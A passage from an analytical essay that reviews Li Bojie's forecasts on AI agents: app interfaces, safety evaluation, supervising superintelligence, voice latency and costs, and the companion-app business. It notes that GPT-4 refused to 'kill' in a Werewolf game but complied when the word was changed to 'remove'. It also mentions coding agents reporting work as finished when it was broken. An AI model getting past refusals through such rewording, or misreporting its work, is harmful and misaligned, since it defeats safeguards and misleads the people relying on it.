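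Business software has gone further. In March 2026 Li pointed out that Google Workspace, Salesforce and Atlassian had begun to let agents access them directly. Their customers mostly pay by subscription, so these firms probably lose little if an agent uses the software instead of a person.

Li was therefore right that interfaces would appear, but wrong to expect them to free users' data, because the app's owner still decides what an assistant may do. His advice to start-ups looks better, since WeChat opened itself to Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo but not to ByteDance, despite its size. Li also thought an agent could probably collect data from apps lawfully for its user's own purposes, but the user's permission may not be enough. According to 定焦One, a US court in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity attributed the agent's actions to the user, but Amazon could still block the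 agent under its terms of service.

### Who can judge the work

Li begins his remarks on AI safety with Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly "kill" others and lie about it. GPT-4 sometimes refused to kill anyone, but played along if the prompt said "remove" or "exile" instead. Li observed that if a model plays the role, people can call it a safety loophole, but if it refuses, it fails the task. He wanted evaluators to report safety and usefulness together, because a model that answers nothing is safe but useless. The two don't always conflict. A payroll assistant that admits it is unsure of its query is both safer and more useful than one that guesses.

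Li described two camps on superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, and joined neither. Accelerationists think that technology is neutral and needs no special restrictions. Some go further and expect AI to replace humans, whose bodies are badly suited to space travel. They see no reason to bind a superintelligence to human values, which it might view the way people today view feudalism. The "superalignment" camp compares AI to nuclear weapons and wants it always to follow human intentions. Li put Elon Musk among the accelerationists, which is doubtful, since Musk had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

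Li questioned how a weaker intelligence could supervise a stronger one. He reported an answer from Jan Leike, then co-lead of OpenAI's superalignment team, that evaluating an output is easier than generating it. A diner can judge a dish without being a chef. Similarly, people might compare two answers from a superintelligence and reward the better one, much as companies already trained chatbots on human ratings.

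Li's database example is a good objection to this, though he never connects the two. A diner can judge a dish by tasting it, but the manager can't tell whether a number from the database is right by looking at it. To check it, she would have to read SQL and know how the company stores its records, which is most of what she would need to write the query herself. A superintelligence's work would probably resemble the query more often than the dish. Leike's principle could still hold for specialists, since a database engineer can usually check a query faster than write one, but then somebody has to employ the engineer.

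People could also use a second model as the checker. Li's team tried this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on tau-bench, a test of how well agents use tools. Before the agent spoke to a customer or did anything irreversible, such as cancelling a flight, a second copy of the model approved or rejected the step. Success rose from 56% to 64%. Li examined the airline part of the test, which has only 50 tasks, so a gain of that size amounts to four more successes.

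Claude Sonnet 4 then analysed the 18 remaining failures. It attributed six to the agent and 12 to bad reference answers, including eight that broke the test's rules. Li concluded that the human annotators had made more mistakes than the AI. If so, the agent's real success rate was closer to 88%. But the model was judging its own work, and it reviewed only the failures. With so many bad reference answers, some of the 32 successes may have been wrong too. In the same talk, Li called evaluation the hardest part of getting agents to learn from experience, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that evaluation is the easy part.

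Scores based on repeated attempts have the same problem. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, Alita, a research agent in Li's October slides, solved about 75% of tasks on its first attempt and 87% within three. The extra 12 points help only users who can tell which of the three answers is right.

### The junior employee grows up

Over time, Li compared AI to more capable junior employees. In a March 2025 interview, GeekPark's *AI Agent, Destined to Explode?!*, he compared the agent Manus to an intern or a beginning doctoral student. Manus could read ten papers, look up unfamiliar terms and turn the results into a decent slide presentation. By October he was comparing the best models to top graduates, who are clever and knowledgeable but have never done the job.

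Inexperience is a different fault from unreliability. Li's example is an agent that phones a company for its user and learns that customer service wants the last four digits of a credit card. Next time, it should ask the user for them before it calls. Li argued that a better base model would not solve this, because companies' procedures keep changing and are often not public. The agent has to write down what it learned and look it up later. This differs considerably from the essay, because it makes part of usefulness depend on memory, which he had treated as the job of the surrounding system. In June he had said outright that developers shouldn't wait for base models to improve.

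The other problem Li stressed was real-time interaction. If a salesperson on the phone offers a new plan, a model that answers instantly may accept a bad deal, while one that reasons first may leave ten seconds of silence. His solution was to let the agent stall as people do. It asks the caller to confirm the price and keeps reasoning while it waits for the reply.

By March 2026 Li regarded writing code, rather than clicking through interfaces, as the core of a general agent. A slide presentation, for instance, is a compressed folder of code, and an agent can write that code far faster than it can drag boxes around a screen. He described supervising several coding agents the way a technical expert might supervise people at a large company. The agents reported progress, he criticised their designs, and they had a revision ready in an hour instead of a week. He thought the best models knew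 more than he did and had more raw intelligence, although he could still sometimes teach them architecture after they had spent hours on patches.

But he also had to act as their secretary and tester. An agent would stop and ask him to register for an online service, which took 20 minutes. Or it would report that it had finished, but the first button he pressed would produce an error. A real junior employee has the opposite strengths, since almost anyone can fill in a form or try a button. Agents have been improving quickly, so this account from March may already be out of date.

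In the essay, a person reviewed the work before anyone relied on it, but in 2026 Li recommended spot checks of the key code once the architecture was sound. According to his slides, one person with AI produces 40,000 to 50,000 lines of code a day. Reading 45,000 lines in an eight-hour day would mean reading about 94 lines a minute, so most of the code has to go unread or be reviewed by another model.

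## Speed, running cost and revenue: which kind of agent pays

Memory, planning and a second model that checks the first all add time and cost. Li calculated both in detail, mostly for voice, because people will talk to an agent for longer than they will type. In October 2023, he connected Google's speech software to GPT-4 and chatted with it all day, and his roommate assumed he was on the phone to his wife.

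### Joining voice and vision to a language model

A language model works on tokens, so a developer has to turn sound and pictures into something it can process. The most thorough way is to train one model on text, sound and pictures together, as Google did with Gemini. Li thought this was the most promising approach, but it takes a lot of computing power.

Joining existing models is much cheaper. An encoder turns a picture into numbers, and a small connecting layer converts these into the same form as the language model's input tokens. The developer trains only this layer, which Li said costs a few hundred dollars.

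The third way needs no training, because the models pass plain text to each other. One program transcribes the user's speech, the language model writes an answer, and another program reads it aloud. Li considered this the most reliable method for speech in 2023, but it loses the speaker's tone and mood. It is also slow, because each program waits for a whole sentence before it starts.

### The delay in a voice call

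Li estimated the delay of the text method from the usual speed of each part:

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Waiting to be sure the user has finished | 0.5 |
| Speech recognition | 0.5 |
| Writing a first sentence of 20 tokens, at 50 a second | 0.4 |
| Turning that sentence into speech | 0.3 |
| Network | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **1.8** |

Li also says the model takes 0.2 seconds to produce its first token. If that comes on top of the 0.4 seconds, the total is 2.0 seconds, which matches a rounder sum later in the essay. Pictures add no wait, since the program can process them in 0.9 seconds, during the 1.1 seconds it spends on the user's speech.

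The 1.8 seconds was a calculation. In the October 2024 podcast interview, Li recalled that his firm's first voice demo, at the end of 2023, took five seconds to respond. By the time of the essay the firm had reached 1.5 seconds, and Li thought it would be hard to get below one second without a model trained directly on sound. This was too pessimistic, as by October the firm had reached 500 to 600 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card. The half-second pause alone would use up nearly all of that, so Li must have shortened it or left it out of the count.

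Much of the gain came from ordinary engineering. For example, Li found that OpenAI's service took 0.4 seconds to start answering on the American West Coast but one second in Asia. Distance explains only about 0.2 seconds of the difference, and he attributed the rest to the messages computers exchange to open a connection.

The delay returned once voice agents had to do difficult work. In *Two Clouds Over Agents*, Li (2025) listed waits of "tens of seconds" in voice interaction as a core problem. His next company, Pine AI, runs a fast model that listens and talks alongside a slower one that reasons and uses tools. According to Pine AI's *The most natural human-computer interface is your voice* (2026), the fast model can listen while it speaks, so it can handle interruptions and does not have to wait for a pause.

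Pine tested its system on the voice version of τ²-bench, in which a simulated customer phones about a flight, a purchase or a phone contract. The system completed 78% of the 278 tasks, compared with 67% for xAI's best speech model, 44% for Google's and 35% for OpenAI's. These are Pine's own figures, so the differences between versions of the same company's model are more informative, because Pine had no stake in them. Without the extra reasoning, xAI's model completed only 38%, and Google's fell to 29% at its lowest reasoning setting. Speech models can now respond quickly, but they complete fewer of these tasks when they reason less.

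### Keeping the cache between turns

In 2023, programs usually sent the whole conversation again for every reply, and the operator recomputed the KV cache each time. Li wanted to keep the cache so the model could take in a few new words at a time, as a listener does. Speech arrives at no more than about five tokens a second, while a model can generate over 50, so the graphics card would be idle most of the time. Li therefore proposed moving the cache to the computer's cheaper main memory and loading it back once a second. He estimated that the cache of a model with 7 billion weights would take up less than 100 MB and that each transfer would take 10 milliseconds.

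This figure only fits a short conversation. Mistral 7B, one of the models Li used, has 32 layers, so the cache needs

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or about 0.13 MB per token

At that rate, 100 MB holds about 760 tokens, or two and a half minutes of continuous speech. With the 8,000 tokens that Li assumes for a game character, the cache is about 1 GB and takes a tenth of a second to load. Ten such conversations would keep the connection to the card constantly busy. The idea still works, but each card can serve far fewer callers than Li's figure implies.

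Li wrote that no provider sold access to a stored cache, and he guessed that it would suit live voice best, because a user who types may not reply for several minutes while the cache occupies memory. But in August 2024, DeepSeek and Anthropic both began charging about a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, and DeepSeek avoided the memory problem by storing caches on disk. Such discounts are now common, and they are especially useful for task-solving agents, because an agent that takes 50 steps sends nearly the same history 50 times.

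### What an hour of conversation costs

Li's main example is a game character that talks with a player five times a minute. Each exchange uses 8,000 tokens of context, which cost $0.08 at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, and a 500-token reply, which costs $0.015. Li gives the total as $26 an hour, but 300 exchanges at $0.095 each come to $28.50. He is right that most of the money goes on input.

He then lists cheaper options, using the price of 1,000 exchanges. The hourly figures below follow from those prices, except that the first row uses his $0.095 per exchange:

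| Model | Per 1,000 exchanges | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | $95 | $28.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | $9 | $2.70 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, rented by use | $5 | $1.50 |
| Mixtral 8x7B on the firm's own data-centre cards | $2 | $0.60 |
| 7B model, rented by use | $1.70 | $0.51 |
| 7B model on the firm's own consumer card | $0.40 | $0.12 |

Li gives $0.075 an hour for the last option. He seems to have divided $26 by 346, his ratio between the most expensive and cheapest options. But that ratio is based on a cost of $135 for 1,000 GPT-4 exchanges, while his own figure of $0.095 per exchange gives $95. With the correct figures, the cost falls by a factor of about 240.

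It depends on keeping the card busy, though. Li says that an average use of 30% is quite good, and that a firm's own data-centre cards may therefore cost more than renting. If his $0.40 also assumes constant use, the price at 30% would be $1.33, not much below the $1.70 for renting, and the fall would be about 70-fold. Li also told Feng, Chen and Su, in *Interview with Huawei 'Genius Youth' Li Bojie (Part 2)*, that buying a few servers and installing them in a data centre took two months.

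The cheap model also has to be good enough. Li thought a 7B model was enough for simple role-play. But in October 2024 he recalled that the open models his firm started with often talked nonsense after 20 rounds of dialogue. A player who speaks five times a minute would reach 20 rounds in four minutes. Li said newer models of the same size no longer had the problem.

The error in the hourly cost matters more when compared with what users would pay. Li wrote that it was already hard to charge one yuan, about $0.14, for an hour of voice chat. The text model would use about half of that at $0.075 an hour and most of it at $0.12, and the firm would still have to pay for speech. The Zhihu talk gives the price as one dollar an hour, which would leave a comfortable margin, so the sevenfold difference in price alone could decide whether the business is viable.

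Speech was the other large expense. ElevenLabs, whose voice cloning Li rated best, charged $0.18 per 1,000 characters. Li put the cost of running the open model VITS himself at $0.0005, or 360 times less. An agent that speaks for half of an hour-long call says about 36,000 characters, at five tokens a second and four characters a token. That costs $6.48 with ElevenLabs and under two cents with VITS. However, Li was comparing a retail price with the cost of computing alone, and he admitted that VITS did not sound as good.

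By October 2024, Li put the cost of his firm's whole voice service at less than "3 cents" an hour, compared with 120 yuan for OpenAI's real-time speech service. The currency of the cents is unclear in the translation, but even if they are US cents, his service would be more than 500 times cheaper. Li concluded that model costs were "no longer an issue" and that many applications could be free to users, like other internet services.

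Generating video was still far too expensive for a live companion. Li estimated that an open model needed an hour on a graphics card costing $0.50 an hour to make one minute of video. Live video would need 60 such cards, at $30 an hour, even if a developer could make them work together without delay.

Prices have continued to fall, but companies now use far more tokens. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, reported in its December 2025 listing document that its cost of sales, over 90% of it for running models, had fallen from 125% of revenue in 2023 to 77% in the first nine months of 2025. The figure was 82% in the first half of 2026, based on MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The company was using 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January, according to company publicity carried in 财经网's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍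 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026). Li was right that the price of a given ability would fall quickly, but model costs are still an issue, at least for MiniMax.

### Which kind is worth more

In his January 2024 talk, Li said that useful agents had higher value. In his March essay, he said this was true only in the long term and that interesting agents were worth more in the short term, which was why his company had chosen them. The company was already making human-like agents in January, so his later view fits its business better.

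Li argues that in the long term, useful agents will let people do things they could not do before. Teaching, counselling and legal advice also earn more than casual chat, though customers expect quality and a brand they trust. In the short term, he thought models were too unreliable for such work. He saw useful agents mainly as personal assistants, which suited makers of phones, operating systems and other hardware better than start-ups. An interesting agent mostly needed good engineering around the model, which a small firm could supply.

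A guest on the Zhihu panel disagreed with Li's January answer, arguing that entertainment and social life are part of human nature and that most of the largest internet companies are in those fields. The guest thought people stopped using voice companions because the products were poor and left them with nothing to talk about. People would pay, the guest argued, if a companion gave real emotional support or a character made a game more absorbing. Li wrote in the essay that this made a lot of sense.

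The guest was probably right that weak early products are a poor guide to eventual demand. The comparison with the internet giants is less convincing. Social networks are valuable largely because a user's friends are already there, and a private companion has no such advantage. Most social networks also earn their money from advertisers and spend very little on each extra hour of use. An AI companion has to generate every reply, which costs money, so Li's cost calculations matter for the guest's argument too. Google and Amazon became giants by being useful, since they helped people find and buy things.

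Li's essay gives two contradictory figures for the monthly revenue of Character.AI, a companion app: a few hundred thousand dollars and tens of millions. With tens of millions of users, the lower figure works out to a cent or two per user a month and the higher to about a dollar. MiniMax's accounts make the higher figure doubtful. Its consumer apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and in the first half of 2026 they earned about $7 million a month, including revenue from its video generator.

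Li also expected the engineering around the model to protect his firm from competitors, but his essay already contains a counterexample. A new open model could copy a voice from one minute of sound better than his firm could from several hours, which made most of the firm's voice-training software redundant. Li replied that a firm could simply switch to the new technology, but its competitors could switch too. By October 2024 he said that better base models had also overtaken the firm's work on character, since a good prompt might now be enough. His fine-tuned models had also lost other abilities, so one that sounded like Trump might fail at primary-school arithmetic.

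### What happened to Li's company

The company's main commercial success was a way to produce large numbers of anime avatars in a consistent style, which is neither kind of agent. Leiphone's *我所知道的李博杰* (2026), a profile based on a three-hour interview, calls the company Metagent and says that it never had more than eight people. The company first tried to build an "operating system" for models, failed to raise money and supported itself with contract work such as image generation. Revenue later reached a few million dollars.

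The firm then tried both uses the Zhihu guest had recommended. Its interactive games failed because the team knew too little about players and game design. The voice companions worked technically, and the companion service CandyAI became a customer. But the team decided it was better at supplying technology than at running a consumer product. Li left for Pine AI, and Metagent closed about a year later.

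Li told Leiphone that he "didn't really understand AI" in 2023, especially large-model technology as a whole. This fits the essay fairly well, since his advice on delays and costs, which drew on his systems training, has held up better than his confidence in fine-tuning. He described the venture as a year and a half wasted, though he felt he had learned from it. One small company's failure doesn't show whether companion agents can be profitable, especially when its founder blames inexperience.

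Pine AI sells a useful agent that phones companies on behalf of customers in the United States to dispute medical bills, cancel subscriptions or get hotel refunds. Leiphone reports that Pine got one customer's surgery bill of more than $9,000 halved. Two of Li's former colleagues, Stanley Wei and Vincent Sun, founded the company, and Li joined in return for shares. By March 2025 he was appearing in public as its chief scientist. Li's essay had treated fast, natural speech as part of what makes an agent interesting, but at Pine it also helps with practical tasks such as getting money back from a hospital.

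### Revenue since the essay

The best recent figures come from MiniMax, which sells both consumer apps and access to its models:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer apps | $21.2 million (70%) | $42.6 million (37%) |
| Model access and business services | $9.2 million (30%) | $73.9 million (63%) |

The business side's lead has since grown. 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026) reports that MiniMax's chief executive said in August 2026 that the business side accounted for about 80% of annualised revenue of over $800 million. The revenue figure is a projection of current sales over a year, not money already earned.

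These categories only roughly match Li's two kinds of agent. The consumer figure includes the video generator Hailuo, and MiniMax does not report Talkie's revenue separately. Some business customers may also use the models to build companions. But MiniMax designed its latest language model for programming and agents, and 财经网 reported the company's observation that computing demand from agents was growing faster than the number of users or messages. A single task can involve many calls to the model, and a company that charges by the token earns money on each one.

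Companions have had some commercial success. MiniMax's consumer revenue doubled in a year, and the number of people paying for its consumer products rose from about 120,000 in 2023 to nearly 1.8 million in the first nine months of 2025. But useful agents seem to have overtaken companions in about two years, so what Li expected in the "long term" happened quickly. Neither kind of agent has made MiniMax profitable. The company lost $358 million in the first half of 2026, about three times its revenue.

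Li's warning that personal assistants would suit large companies also looks mostly right. Mark Zuckerberg said in October 2026 that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, within a month and a half, as CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. In December, OpenAI opened its own agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* describes agents that can browse, send email and shop without waiting for a request. Account numbers don't show how many people keep using an assistant or whether it makes money.

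But Li had expected makers of phones and operating systems to have the advantage, and neither Meta nor OpenAI built its position on either product. Their agents can work through the email and other accounts that a user connects, so they depend less on control of the phone. Small companies are still competing too, including Instinct, a start-up with a rival agent. Pine has found a narrower opening in phone complaints. Many of the companies it deals with already have a line for them, so it can often start work without access to their apps.
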